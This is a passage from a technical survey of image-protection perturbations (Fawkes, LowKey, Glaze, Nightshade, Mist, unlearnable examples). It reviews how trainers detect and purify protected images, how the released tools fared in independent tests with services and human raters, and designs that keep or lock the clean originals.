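D-VAE, the purifier that learns from protected images alone, can also separate protected images from clean ones in a mixed dataset. Its first stage estimates a perturbation for every image, and Yu, Wang and colleagues noticed that even the perturbations it estimates for clean images can work as a shortcut. They therefore add the estimated perturbations to all the images, instead of subtracting them, and train a classifier on the result. The classifier learns to rely on the perturbations, so when they test it on the original mixture, it classifies the protected images, which carry these perturbations, correctly but misclassifies most of the clean ones.

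Recall is the share of protected images that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that really are protected. Recall was at least 99.9% for both kinds of noise that they tried. Precision depended heavily on the mixture:

| Share protected | Precision, error-minimising noise | Precision, artificial patterns (LSP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.9 | 47.2 |
| 40% | 86.9 | 80.7 |
| 60% | 93.8 | 91.2 |
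| 80% | 97.8 | 96.8 |

For error-minimising noise, the detector hardly changed from row to row. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean images at every ratio, but the number of clean images fell from 40,000 in the first row to 10,000 in the last. A network that guesses among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so most of these false alarms are probably lucky guesses. With 100 classes, there should be far fewer false alarms.

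When protected images made up 20% of the dataset, D-VAE found nearly all of them, while iterative filtering found fewer than one in five. But D-VAE also wrongly flagged many more clean images.

### Detecting class-wise blurring

CUDA blurs the images of each class with a different filter, so its changes to pixel values aren't limited to 8/255. Many countermeasures fail against it. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (2025), noticed that such images have unusually dark edges, probably because the filter treats the area outside the picture as black. Their detector adds up the red, green and blue values separately along each of the four edges, and a linear classifier uses the resulting 12 numbers to decide whether the image has been filtered.

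The detector sorted 88 to 91% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on 20 classes of ImageNet. But every test set contained only protected images, half with this kind of filter and half with other protections. The results show that the detector can tell one type of protection from others, but not how often it would flag a clean photo with dark edges, such as a street at night. A publisher could probably get around it by filtering a slightly larger picture and cropping off the border.

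This detector is mainly useful for choosing a countermeasure. Li, Wang and colleagues devised a countermeasure for filtered images that moves pixels by small random amounts and blends neighbouring values. It raised average accuracy on CUDA across four networks from 24.92% to 72.41%, while adversarial training reached 47.04%. They describe Zhu, Yu and Gao's detection method as working only for noise within a fixed limit, but Simple Networks Detection did identify a dataset fully protected with CUDA.

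### Detecting Fawkes and LowKey photos

All these methods look for a shortcut without using examples of images protected by the publisher's tool. A trainer who can run the tool can make such examples and train an ordinary classifier on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for faces. They ran photos of 45 celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned MobileNetV2, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, to tell protected photos from clean ones. They trained a detector for each tool on 25 of the people and tested it on the other 20.

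| Protection | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, high setting | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Fawkes, medium setting | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Fawkes, low setting | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| LowKey | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Using a weaker Fawkes setting barely made the photos harder to detect. The detector also worked to some extent on photos from a tool it had not been trained on. After training on Fawkes photos, it found 99.8% of LowKey photos with 99.0% precision. After training on LowKey photos, it found only 43.9% of Fawkes photos, but with no false alarms. It still gave most Fawkes photos a higher score than most clean ones, so a lower threshold would have found more of them.

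Unlike these prepared photos, pictures from the web have been through many kinds of cameras, filters and compression, and the effects might hide the perturbation or resemble it.

### When protected images are rare

The face test set had as many protected photos as clean ones, which makes the precision look better than it would be on the web. If the test had 1,000 of each, a recall of 99.8% would mean the detector flagged 998 protected photos. A precision of 99.8% would mean these were 99.8% of all the photos it flagged, so it also flagged two clean ones, for a false alarm rate of about 0.2%.

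Now suppose a company runs the detector on a million photos, of which one in 1,000 is protected. It flags 998 of the 1,000 protected photos and 0.2% of the 999,000 clean ones, or 1,998. Only about a third of the 2,996 flagged photos are protected, even though the detector's error rates are the same as before.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of photos that are protected, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false alarm rate, then

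$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

| Photos that are protected | Flagged photos that are protected |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 83.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |

Photos protected by Fawkes could plausibly make up one in 1,000 of the photos in a scraped collection. If each of the tool's first 500,000 downloads had led to six protected photos online, and Clearview had collected them all, they would have made up three million of Clearview's three billion photos.

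The estimate of a third is rough, because the false alarm rate was probably calculated from only a few mistakes. If the 20 people in the test had the average number of photos each, they had fewer than 2,000 clean photos in total, and 0.2% of those is about four. The share of flagged photos that are protected would be 50% if the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, and 20% if it were 0.4%.

Low precision may not matter to a trainer who just throws away the flagged photos. In the example, the company loses 1,998 of its 999,000 clean photos and removes all but two of the protected ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that the trainer loses only one usable picture per false alarm. Low precision matters much more to someone who wants to act against the people in the flagged photos.

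### Identifying people who protect themselves

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might target people they detect trying to protect their photos. With one photo per person, the detector would work poorly for this, since two-thirds of the people it flagged in the example would not have protected their photos. But someone who uses Fawkes is likely to use it on many photos, and the police could check them all together.

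If a person has 20 clean photos online, each with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and the mistakes are independent, the detector has about a one in 100,000 chance of flagging three or more. If the person protects all 20, it would almost certainly flag nearly every one. Mistakes may not be independent in practice, because one person's photos often come from the same camera or go through the same beauty filter. Still, protecting every photo, as the Fawkes team recommends, makes a person much easier to identify as a user of the tool.

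### Discarding the images

A trainer who detects and discards the protected images defeats a publisher who wanted to ruin the trainer's model, but not one who wanted to keep the images out of it. Discarding serves the second publisher even better than successful protection, because a discarded image contributes nothing to the model, while images with the older kinds of noise still supplied about a quarter of the possible gain in the dilution experiments.

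For the same reason, a trainer may do slightly better by keeping images with the older noise. By contrast, discarding the protected images in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* from a half-protected CIFAR-10 would raise accuracy by more than 21 points. A publisher who wants its images left out would therefore do better with noise that is easy to detect and lowers accuracy when protected and clean images are mixed.

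If a face recognition company discards the photos it detects as protected, the user benefits only if the company has no clean photos of them, because it then has nothing to match a new picture against. If a few clean photos have leaked, the company can use the detector to pick them out and use them alone, so the user no longer benefits from having more protected photos than clean ones. Detection might also defeat decoy accounts, since Fawkes alters the decoy photos too and the detector would probably flag them.

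### Purifying only the flagged images

A trainer who wants to use the protected images can purify the flagged ones and leave the rest alone. Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by combining iterative filtering with DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model. These are the average accuracies over five protections, in per cent:

| Share protected | No countermeasure | Purify everything | Purify flagged images |
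|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.78 | 85.64 | 92.17 |
| 80% | 87.47 | 85.91 | 90.61 |

Purifying every image was worse than doing nothing, because it damaged the clean ones. Sorting the images first avoided most of this damage, but it beat doing nothing by only 0.39 points when 60% of the images were protected and by about 3 points when 80% were. At 60%, dilution alone had already restored most of the accuracy. Yu, Wang and colleagues likewise used D-VAE to find and then purify protected images, with accuracy above 90% at every ratio they tried.

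False alarms again do little harm for this purpose, since the trainer keeps the flagged clean images and loses only some of their detail. The harm from missed images is also limited, because iterative filtering works worst when few images are protected, which is when protected images usually do the least harm.

The exception is a mixture in which one class or one person is fully protected, like the birds in Huang and colleagues' test. The tests on mixtures varied the share of protected images in the whole dataset and include no results for this case. The trainer might notice that validation accuracy was close to 100% for birds and lower for every other class.

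### Avoiding detection

In 2026, Zhu, Miao and colleagues listed four recent approaches to detection: linear separability, iterative filtering, the edge-based detector and, from 2025, dataset watermarking. A watermark is a hidden mark that someone with the right information can check for, so a publisher who wants trainers to leave its images out could use one to make the images recognisable.

A publisher who wants to ruin a model needs the noise to go undetected. But the noise works because a network learns it more easily than the picture's content, and most of these detectors flag images that are unusually easy to learn. Making the noise harder to learn would hide it better but also make it a weaker shortcut.

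Autoregressive noise shows that protection can be effective and still evade some detectors. It cuts the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on protected images to about 17%. A linear classifier can't detect the noise, and iterative filtering can't separate protected images from clean ones in a mixed dataset. But a two-layer network detects it easily when every image carries it, which is also when it reduces accuracy the most.

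Bayes-error noise might also be hard to detect, because it moves images towards other classes instead of giving the network an easy rule. If a network learns such images slowly, iterative filtering would misclassify them as clean, and a trainer would have trouble removing the images that do the most harm in a mixture.

If anyone can run the protection tool, a trainer can use it to produce thousands of labelled examples and train a detector on whatever the tool changes, even if the publisher makes the noise hard to learn as a shortcut. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed photos of only 25 people to train such a detector.

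## How released protection tools have held up

Many of the methods described so far were never released as tools. A few became tools that anyone could use, including Fawkes and LowKey for faces, and Glaze, Nightshade and Mist for art. Researchers have tested these tools against commercial services and against models the developers did not plan for, and have asked people to judge the results. Such tests are much rarer than benchmark experiments, but they are closer to the conditions that people who rely on these tools face.

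### Face recognition services in 2020

Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on three commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition, and Face++, a Chinese service that Alipay uses to check who is making a payment. They gathered 82 good photos of one team member in varied light and poses. They uploaded 50 to each service under the person's name, then tested whether it recognised the person in the other 32, which were always clean.

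They repeated this with the 50 photos unprotected, protected by a normal "cloak" (their word for the perturbation), and protected by a robust one. They made the normal cloaks with an ordinary feature extractor. For the robust cloaks, they first used adversarial training to make the extractor less sensitive to small changes. A perturbation strong enough to move the features of such an extractor usually moves those of other extractors too, which matters because the companies keep theirs secret.

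The table gives the share of the 32 test photos that each service failed to recognise, in per cent:

| Service | Unprotected | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

All three services recognised the person every time when the uploaded photos were unprotected, so the recognition failures must be due to Fawkes. The Amazon result is perhaps the most impressive, because Rekognition compares photos by similarity instead of training on them, and Shan and colleagues had not designed Fawkes for that kind of system.

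The test is very small, though. A service that misses all 32 photos would probably miss at least 91% of similar photos of the same person, but one person's photos can't show how much protection varies between people. The person had also protected every uploaded photo, which few users could manage. In a separate experiment, protection depended on how many people the system could recognize, rising from 68% with two people to above 99% with more than six.

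These results also apply only to the services as they were in 2020. Companies can replace their models without telling anyone, so a user who protected photos that year could not tell when the protection stopped working.

### Face recognition models that the tools did not target

In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the programs that people were downloading: Fawkes 0.3 (the original release, July 2020), Fawkes 1.0 (a major update, April 2021) and LowKey (January 2021). They tested each against seven feature extractors, using nearest-neighbour matching. They protected all of a user's training photos at the strongest setting and averaged the results over 20 users.

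| Feature extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace (the model Fawkes 0.3 targets) | protects | protects | protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | protects | protects |
| Celeb1M (the model Fawkes 1.0 targets) | fails | protects | protects |
| MagFace | fails | fails | protects |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | fails | fails | fails |

Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on the extractor it was built to fool. This is hard to reconcile with its perfect score on three commercial services a year earlier. The difference between classifiers and nearest-neighbour matching can't fully explain the discrepancy, since Rekognition also matches by similarity. The downloadable program may have made weaker cloaks than the robust ones in the service test, or the services may have used extractors similar to the one Fawkes targeted. Nobody has repeated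 the test in a way that would determine the cause.

The experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is better evidence that protection often fails on models the developers did not target than that it decays with time. They present the results as evidence that a trainer can simply wait for better models, in line with their argument that the trainer acts last. But MagFace appeared in March 2021, eight months after Fawkes 0.3 and a month before Fawkes 1.0, so Fawkes 1.0 was ineffective against an already published model on the day it came out. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and Fawkes 0.3 failed on older models as well as newer ones. For the user the outcome is the same either way, because most future models will also be ones the developers did not target.

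MagFace is more worrying in practice than the CLIP model. It was trained on the same face dataset as Celeb1M but with a different loss, and that was enough to defeat a tool that worked perfectly on Celeb1M. It was also more accurate on ordinary photos, at 96.6%, so even a company that had never heard of Fawkes would have good reason to switch to it. The CLIP model was slightly less accurate than the best face models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built it themselves and knew of no face recognition system based on CLIP.

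They also point out that CLIP can be fooled. A new tool that targeted CLIP would probably protect new photos from all seven extractors, but only until someone published an eighth that resisted the tool.

### Switching to a newer version

Anyone who had used the original Fawkes could install version 1.0, but the photos they had already posted still carried the old perturbation.

The version-switch experiment tests how much an update helps these people. When a user had protected half of their photos with each version, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 protected them all. For the average person in the dataset, roughly 33 photos protected with the old version were therefore enough to cancel almost all of the update's benefit.

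Half is a large share, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not report results for a smaller one. Since a single clean photo defeated the newer tools in another of their tests, a handful of photos with the old protection might well defeat them too. The result also applies only to a trainer that kept the old photos. Someone who had posted no photos before April 2021 would have had full protection against Celeb1M, but none against MagFace.

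### Human ratings of imitated art

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, is the most thorough independent test of the art tools. Two of the group, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the face recognition study. The group tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth was meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it turned out to hinder style imitation too.

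They chose five historical artists, such as Albrecht Dürer and Edward Hopper, and five living artists whose work the generator had probably seen little of. For each artist, they protected 18 pictures, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a shoe". They assumed that no clean pictures had leaked.

The imitator could first try one of four ways of weakening the protection:

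- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to each picture.
- DiffPure adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it. Here the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion XL.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then enlarges the picture with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler. That model learned from noisy pictures, so it removes noise as it enlarges.
- IMPRESS++ is a more elaborate purifier that needs access to the inside of the generator.

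Glaze's developers had already tested a method similar to Noisy Upscaling, which compressed the image as a JPEG before upscaling instead of adding random noise, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnifies the flaws left by JPEG compression but removes random noise well. Replacing the compression with noise turned the failed countermeasure into the best of the four.

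To judge the results, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw two images made from the same prompt, one by a generator fine-tuned on protected art and one by a generator fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. Some questions asked which image had the higher quality, and others which was closer to the artist's style. With five people per comparison, the score for one artist is

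$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}[\text{the rater prefers the image made from protected art}].$$

A score of 50% means that protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means that it worked very well. These are the averages over the ten artists, with quality first and style second:

| Countermeasure | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist |
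|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 / 21.8 | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 |
| Gaussian noising | 20.6 / 31.2 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 |
| DiffPure | 26.6 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2 / 28.6 | 35.4 / 27.8 | 37.4 / 31.6 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45.0 / 44.0 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 |
| Best of the four | 56.6 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

Noisy Upscaling removed most of the protection, but perhaps not all, because raters still preferred the imitation made from unprotected art in 55 to 61% of comparisons.

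The last row is the basis for the claim that the imitations were as good as those made from unprotected art, but it probably overstates the imitator's success. For each prompt, it takes whichever of the four methods' images the raters liked best and compares it with a single attempt from unprotected art. If the same votes both chose the image and scored it, luck alone would raise the score. For example, if each method truly won 40% of votes and each image received five independent votes, the best of the four would score about 62% on average. A fairer comparison would also have allowed four attempts from the unprotected art. Still, a real imitator can make several attempts and keep the best, and it hardly matters to an artist whether the copy is quite as good as one made from unprotected art.

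The first row shows that even without any countermeasure, raters preferred the image made from Glaze-protected art in 22 to 31% of comparisons. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* gives Glaze's reported success rate as over 92% in ideal conditions and over 85% against countermeasures. Hönig and colleagues calculate that, on their scale, the Glaze developers' own evaluation implies a score of at most 10%. They traced the gap to small differences in the program used for fine-tuning. The developers' program used an older version of Stable Diffusion than their paper stated and made worse imitations even from unprotected art, so the developers had in effect tested Glaze against a weak imitator.

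Protection also varied widely between artists. With Noisy Upscaling against Glaze, the quality score was 12% for one of the living artists and 56% for Alphonse Mucha. The artist with the low score was hard to imitate anyway, since fine-tuning on the unprotected pictures had also given poor results. An artist cannot know in advance which case applies.

The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached, hoping to recruit them as the Glaze team had, were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. A few did say that the imitations of their own work had succeeded. Lay raters are a reasonable substitute if the worry is lost customers, since most customers aren't artists either, but they are less suited to judging whether an imitation captures what an artist considers distinctive.

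Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist appeared after the study had ended. Hönig and colleagues tested Noisy Upscaling against both, using pictures by one artist, Stanislav Voloshin, whose work was also used in the BridgePure tests. They judged by eye that it still worked, which is much weaker evidence than the study's ratings.

### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze Project responded in June 2024 by releasing version 2.1, with changes meant to resist Noisy Upscaling. It confirmed that the method had a "significant impact" on version 1 and some impact on version 2.0, and thanked the researchers for telling it in advance.

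The team's main technical objection was that the method damages the art. Adding a lot of noise makes the upscaler replace many of the picture's pixels with guesses, which removes some of the artist's own detail along with the perturbation. The team expected this to matter little for smooth, flat styles such as cartoons, but much more for faces and heavily textured work.

The published ratings give little support to the objection that Noisy Upscaling destroys fine detail. If it did, imitations of Dürer, whose prints consist of fine lines, should suffer more than imitations of Hopper, who painted large smooth areas, whichever protection tool was used. Dürer's quality score was lower against Glaze, at 26% to Hopper's 56%, but both artists scored 38% against Mist, and Dürer scored higher against Anti-DreamBooth, at 42% to 34%. Each figure rests on only 50 votes, so these results don't refute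 the objection.

The team later qualified its reply, because its first tests had used its own version of Noisy Upscaling and the researchers' code, once shared, produced better images. The team maintained that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and posted sample pictures but no ratings. Others, including Wang and colleagues with BridgePure, have since reported removing version 2.1's perturbations, though they too judged the results by eye.

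The Glaze team had objected that an earlier purifier, IMPRESS, worked poorly on living artists and that its developers relied on automatic scores. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections. They used human raters, and Noisy Upscaling scored 43.5% for living artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

### LightShed

Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It is trained on clean and protected versions of the same pictures. It first detects whether a picture carries a known kind of perturbation, then estimates the perturbation and removes it. It flagged 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and no clean ones. A single trained model could detect the perturbations of several tools, including Glaze.

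The face-image detector tested in 2021 was nearly as accurate on a balanced test set, but in a large scrape even its low false-alarm rate would have produced far more false alarms than correct detections. A detector with no false alarms would avoid this problem, but no finite test can establish that the rate is exactly zero. A scrape of the whole web also contains screenshots, scans, film grain and other content that might look like a perturbation.

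Nightshade's developers hoped that companies would find it easier to leave protected art alone. A company that can only detect protected pictures may do that, but one that can also remove the protection has no need to. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster said that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having companies train on their work without consent.

The researchers present LightShed as a way to help people build better tools. They offer the code on their project page only by email request and for research. This might slow down someone trying to imitate one artist, but a company could build its own version from the published method and the free tools.

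As of July 2026, the Glaze Project's website listed two known attacks on Glaze, IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling, but not LightShed.

### What services and human raters can measure

A test on a commercial service covers everything the company does to a photo, such as cropping, compression and applying its threshold for declaring a match, even though the tester knows none of the details. Benchmarks cover only the steps their designers thought of. For instance, normal cloaks gave 100% protection on Azure and none on Face++, and users could not have predicted which result to expect from experiments on public models.

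Human raters can judge qualities that have no good automatic measure, such as style. Classification accuracy doesn't apply to style, and both Hönig and colleagues and the Glaze team consider automatic similarity scores unreliable for it. Raters can also notice when an image has the right style but many artefacts, so raters in the study were asked about style and quality separately.

Benchmarks are much better than commercial services for finding out why protection fails. An experimenter can keep the network, training method and noise the same and change only the share of clean images, as Huang and colleagues did in their dilution tests. On a service, every mixture would require uploading a new set of photos, and the company might update its model between uploads. Benchmark tests are also easier to repeat, because anyone can still train a ResNet-18 on the protected images of 2021, while nobody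 outside Microsoft can run the Azure model of 2020.

Another advantage of CIFAR-10 results is that each uses 10,000 test images, enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point. The Fawkes service test used 32 photos. In the Glaze study, each artist's score came from 50 votes, so even a 15-point difference between two artists could be due to chance.

Most importantly, benchmarks can test a protection against a trainer who knows exactly how it works. The services in the Fawkes test had made no special effort to resist it, so those results are little evidence of how well Fawkes would work against a company that did.

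Tests on services and people are still rare. In their August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evidence beyond controlled benchmarks "remains scarce".

### The art tools in late 2026

In September 2026, the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page listed Glaze 2.2 as the current Windows release. The announcement mentions support for newer graphics cards, and the last update that the page describes as a response to an attack is version 2.1. Nightshade has changed even less. In May 2026, the Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page still listed version 1.0.2, an April 2024 fix for Mac computers, as the latest. It advises artists whose style might be copied to apply Nightshade and then Glaze, rather than post images protected with Nightshade alone. The team was still testing how the two perturbations interact.

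Image generators have changed a great deal over the same period. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects protection. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models, along with a simple instruction such as "Denoise this image". They tested four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and the image generator of OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adapting any of them to the protection.

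Image-editing models removed the perturbations added by six protection schemes. In a user study on Mist, the cleaned pictures kept their quality and style, and the method did clearly better than LightShed, which is surprising because LightShed learns from matched pairs and the editing models had none. Larger and more capable models removed perturbations better, although nobody had built them for that purpose. This is strong evidence that protection can fail as image-editing models improve in general.

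Pleimling and colleagues then tried to strengthen two of the protections by including the editing model when they calculated the perturbation, but the model still removed it. They see more promise in perturbations that alter a picture's coarse structure. VINE, a watermarking scheme that works this way, withstood the editing models better, but trimming 0.7% off the picture destroyed the watermark.

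These results may slightly overstate how well an imitator would do. In at least half of the case studies, Pleimling and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions and reported the best, and a real imitator wouldn't have the clean original to compare against. The user study was about Mist, so it is not a direct test of Glaze 2.2. There seem to be no human ratings of imitations made from art protected with Glaze 2.1 or 2.2, and the only large set of ratings for Glaze is for version 1.1.1.

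A generator could also become resistant to protection tools without anyone cleaning the pictures first. Glaze and Mist work largely by misleading the encoder, the part of the generator that compresses a picture into a code. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an encoder and decoder built to withstand small perturbations. Stable Diffusion's standard version reconstructed pictures altered by Glaze, Mist and the similar tool PhotoGuard poorly, while the new version reconstructed them well. If developers adopted the new version for its other benefits, protected art would become easier to imitate.

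Some imitation no longer involves fine-tuning. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image mode to ChatGPT that could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists. The Glaze Project states that Glaze gives little or no protection to styles a generator has already learned, so it would not have helped here. Glaze is meant for artists whose styles generators haven't yet learned, and their number shrinks as companies train on more pictures.

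### Whether trainers really filter protected images

People have tried to get around Glaze outside the laboratory. In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, an undated post that seems to date from soon after the tool's release, Spawning reported that it had apparently bypassed Glaze. Spawning had an interest in the result because it runs a rival scheme that lets artists opt out of AI training, but it shared its findings with Glaze's developers. In his 2023 talk, Shan showed an attempt to imitate a protected painting by the artist Karla Ortiz as an example of attempts to bypass Glaze "in the wild".

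These were attempts on individual pictures. Neither the tools' makers nor the researchers who broke them report seeing a company detect protected images in a real scrape and then discard or clean them. Companies might do this without saying so. They might also do nothing, because protected images are too rare to affect a model trained on billions of pictures, or because their ordinary processing already removes most of the perturbation.

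An outsider could test how Nightshade holds up against a company's image generator by planting pictures online. A researcher might invent two creatures with made-up names and post many drawings of each, applying Nightshade to the drawings of only one. If a later generator could draw the unprotected creature but had not learned the other, the company had probably filtered out the protected drawings. If it drew both correctly, either the company had cleaned the protected drawings or Nightshade had not worked. If it drew the protected creature as something else entirely, Nightshade would have worked as its developers intended.

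## Publishing only protected images and deleting the originals

Most of the failures described so far began when the trainer obtained a clean image. A publisher who can't find a lasting perturbation might therefore try to control the clean images instead. After publishing the protected versions, the publisher can store the originals privately, delete them but keep a key that reverses the protection, or delete them without keeping a key.

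| Design | Who can still train normally | What can leak from the publisher | What the publisher can redo later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the originals | The publisher and anyone it shares them with | Some or all of the originals | Test the protection, or make a new one from clean images |
| Keep a key | Anyone with the key | The key, which works on every published image | The same, as long as the key survives |
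| Delete the originals | Nobody, unless clean copies survive elsewhere | No clean images | Very little without new clean images |

### Keeping the originals

*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the first design. It describes a social media company that also trains its own models on its users' photos, so its advantage over rivals depends on being the only one with the clean versions.

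To make the noise, the company first trains a network on its clean images. It then works out how the network's parameters would have to change for the network to get those images wrong. Finally, it alters the images so that ordinary training on them pushes the parameters in that same direction, by minimising

$$\mathcal{A}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{wrong}},\,g(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{wrong}}\|\;\|g(\Delta)\|}.$$

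Each $g$ is a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that sets the direction of a training step. The company computes $g(\Delta)$ from the images with their perturbations $\Delta$, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ from the clean images. The result is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 65.70% accuracy when trained on clean images, 37.58% when the perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and 27.49% when the limit was 16/255. A rival's model with 37.58% accuracy on a thousand classes would still be of some use, but the company's own model would be 28 points more accurate. The same group's later targeted noise cut accuracy to 1.57% with the same amount of training, so a company that publishes only protected images could now protect them much better.

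The effect on face recognition was smaller. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the share of people that a ResNet-18 identified correctly fell from 91.02% to 85.54% at 8/255 and to 61.53% at 16/255. Fowl and colleagues argue that a few percentage points can be enough for a commercial advantage. That may be true for a company competing on accuracy, but a drop that small would do little to protect the people in the photos.

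Keeping the originals gives the publisher the most options if a trainer defeats the perturbation. The publisher can use the clean images to make and test a new perturbation within the usual limit, but this doesn't change the copies that trainers have already saved.

### Protecting photos as users upload them

A social media company has to protect photos as they arrive, before it has them all. In the formula above, each image's perturbation depends on the others, because $\|g(\Delta)\|$ is the length of a gradient summed over the whole dataset. The numerator is a sum with one term per image, so Fowl and colleagues remove the dependence by treating $\|g(\Delta)\|$ as a constant. The noise for a new photo then depends only on that photo, the trained network and $g_{\text{wrong}}$, and the company can compute it at upload.

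They tested this on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on clean images exceeded 90% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on the protected images. The first column is the share of the clean data that the company used to train its own network and estimate $g_{\text{wrong}}$.

| Clean data used | Images protected together | Images protected one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.66 | – |
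| 10% | 44.09 | 36.42 |
| 5% | 74.64 | 59.59 |

Protecting images one at a time didn't weaken the protection, but it may not have strengthened it either, because results for this noise varied a lot. In another test with what seems to be the same set-up, images protected together allowed 55.34% accuracy.

The bottom row matters more for the choice of design. The protection worked about as well with 5,000 clean images as with all 50,000, but it was much weaker with 2,500. A company that protects photos at upload therefore needs a fair number of clean images to start with, or at least a network already trained on them.

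Besides the company, each user also still has the clean original on a phone and can post it on another site or send it to friends. This weakness comes from the situation rather than the protection method, and none of these experiments measured it.

### Keeping a key that reverses the protection

A photographer may want to keep scrapers from using her pictures but sell the right to train on them. With the method Peng and Chen (2022) propose in *Learnability Lock*, she could send each buyer a small key instead of the original files, which might be large. In their *SoK* review, Zhang and colleagues classify this method as a reversible form of error-minimising noise.

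The simpler of its two versions multiplies each value in an image by one number and adds another:

$$x' = w^{(y)}\odot x + b^{(y)},\qquad x = \big(x'-b^{(y)}\big)\oslash w^{(y)}$$

The first equation locks the image and the second unlocks it. The symbols $\odot$ and $\oslash$ stand for value-by-value multiplication and division. Every class $y$ has its own $w$ and $b$, which together make up the key. Peng and Chen keep each entry of $w$ within about 1.6% of 1 and each entry of $b$ within 4 brightness levels of 0, so no value changes by more than 8 levels.

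Suppose that, at one position in pictures of cats, $w$ is 1.01 and $b$ is 3. A red value of 200 becomes 200 × 1.01 + 3 = 205. A buyer with the key computes (205 − 3) / 1.01 and gets 200 back. In another cat picture, a red value of 100 at the same position becomes 104. The first value rose by 5 and the second by 4, so a trainer can't unlock every cat picture by subtracting one fixed pattern.

The publisher finds $w$ and $b$ by the same kind of alternation as in the original error-minimising method, except that it adjusts these numbers instead of the noise itself. For CIFAR-10, the key has 3,072 × 2 × 10 = 61,440 numbers, about a quarter of a megabyte, while the images take up about 150 megabytes. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 in per cent:

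| Dataset | Original images | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.60 | 12.38 | 90.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.46 | 8.58 | 67.16 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 81.57 | 9.97 | 81.90 |

The second version uses a small network for each class to compute the noise from the image. Its key has only about 30,000 numbers. The noise depends on the original image, which the buyer doesn't have, so the buyer can't remove it in one step. The buyer estimates the noise from the locked image, subtracts it, estimates the noise again from the result, and repeats this a few times. A ResNet-18 reached 91.95% on CIFAR-10 images unlocked this way.

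With either version, the publisher can delete the originals and still recover nearly exact copies. Recovery works best if the published files are unchanged. If a website resizes the images, their pixels no longer line up with the numbers in the simpler key.

### What a leaked key costs

If one original leaks from a private store, the trainer gets one clean image, but a leaked key unlocks every image in the dataset, including copies that trainers saved years earlier. The publisher can lock future images with a new key, but the old key will still unlock the saved copies.

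Peng and Chen considered a publisher who locks the same images separately for two clients. When they tried to open one locked copy of CIFAR-10 with the key to another, accuracy stayed between 11.35% and 19.83%. They conclude that a partial leak of keys would not expose the other copies. Those copies would stay locked, but they contain the same pictures, so anyone with one key and its matching copy already has the originals. Separate keys help when each one protects different pictures.

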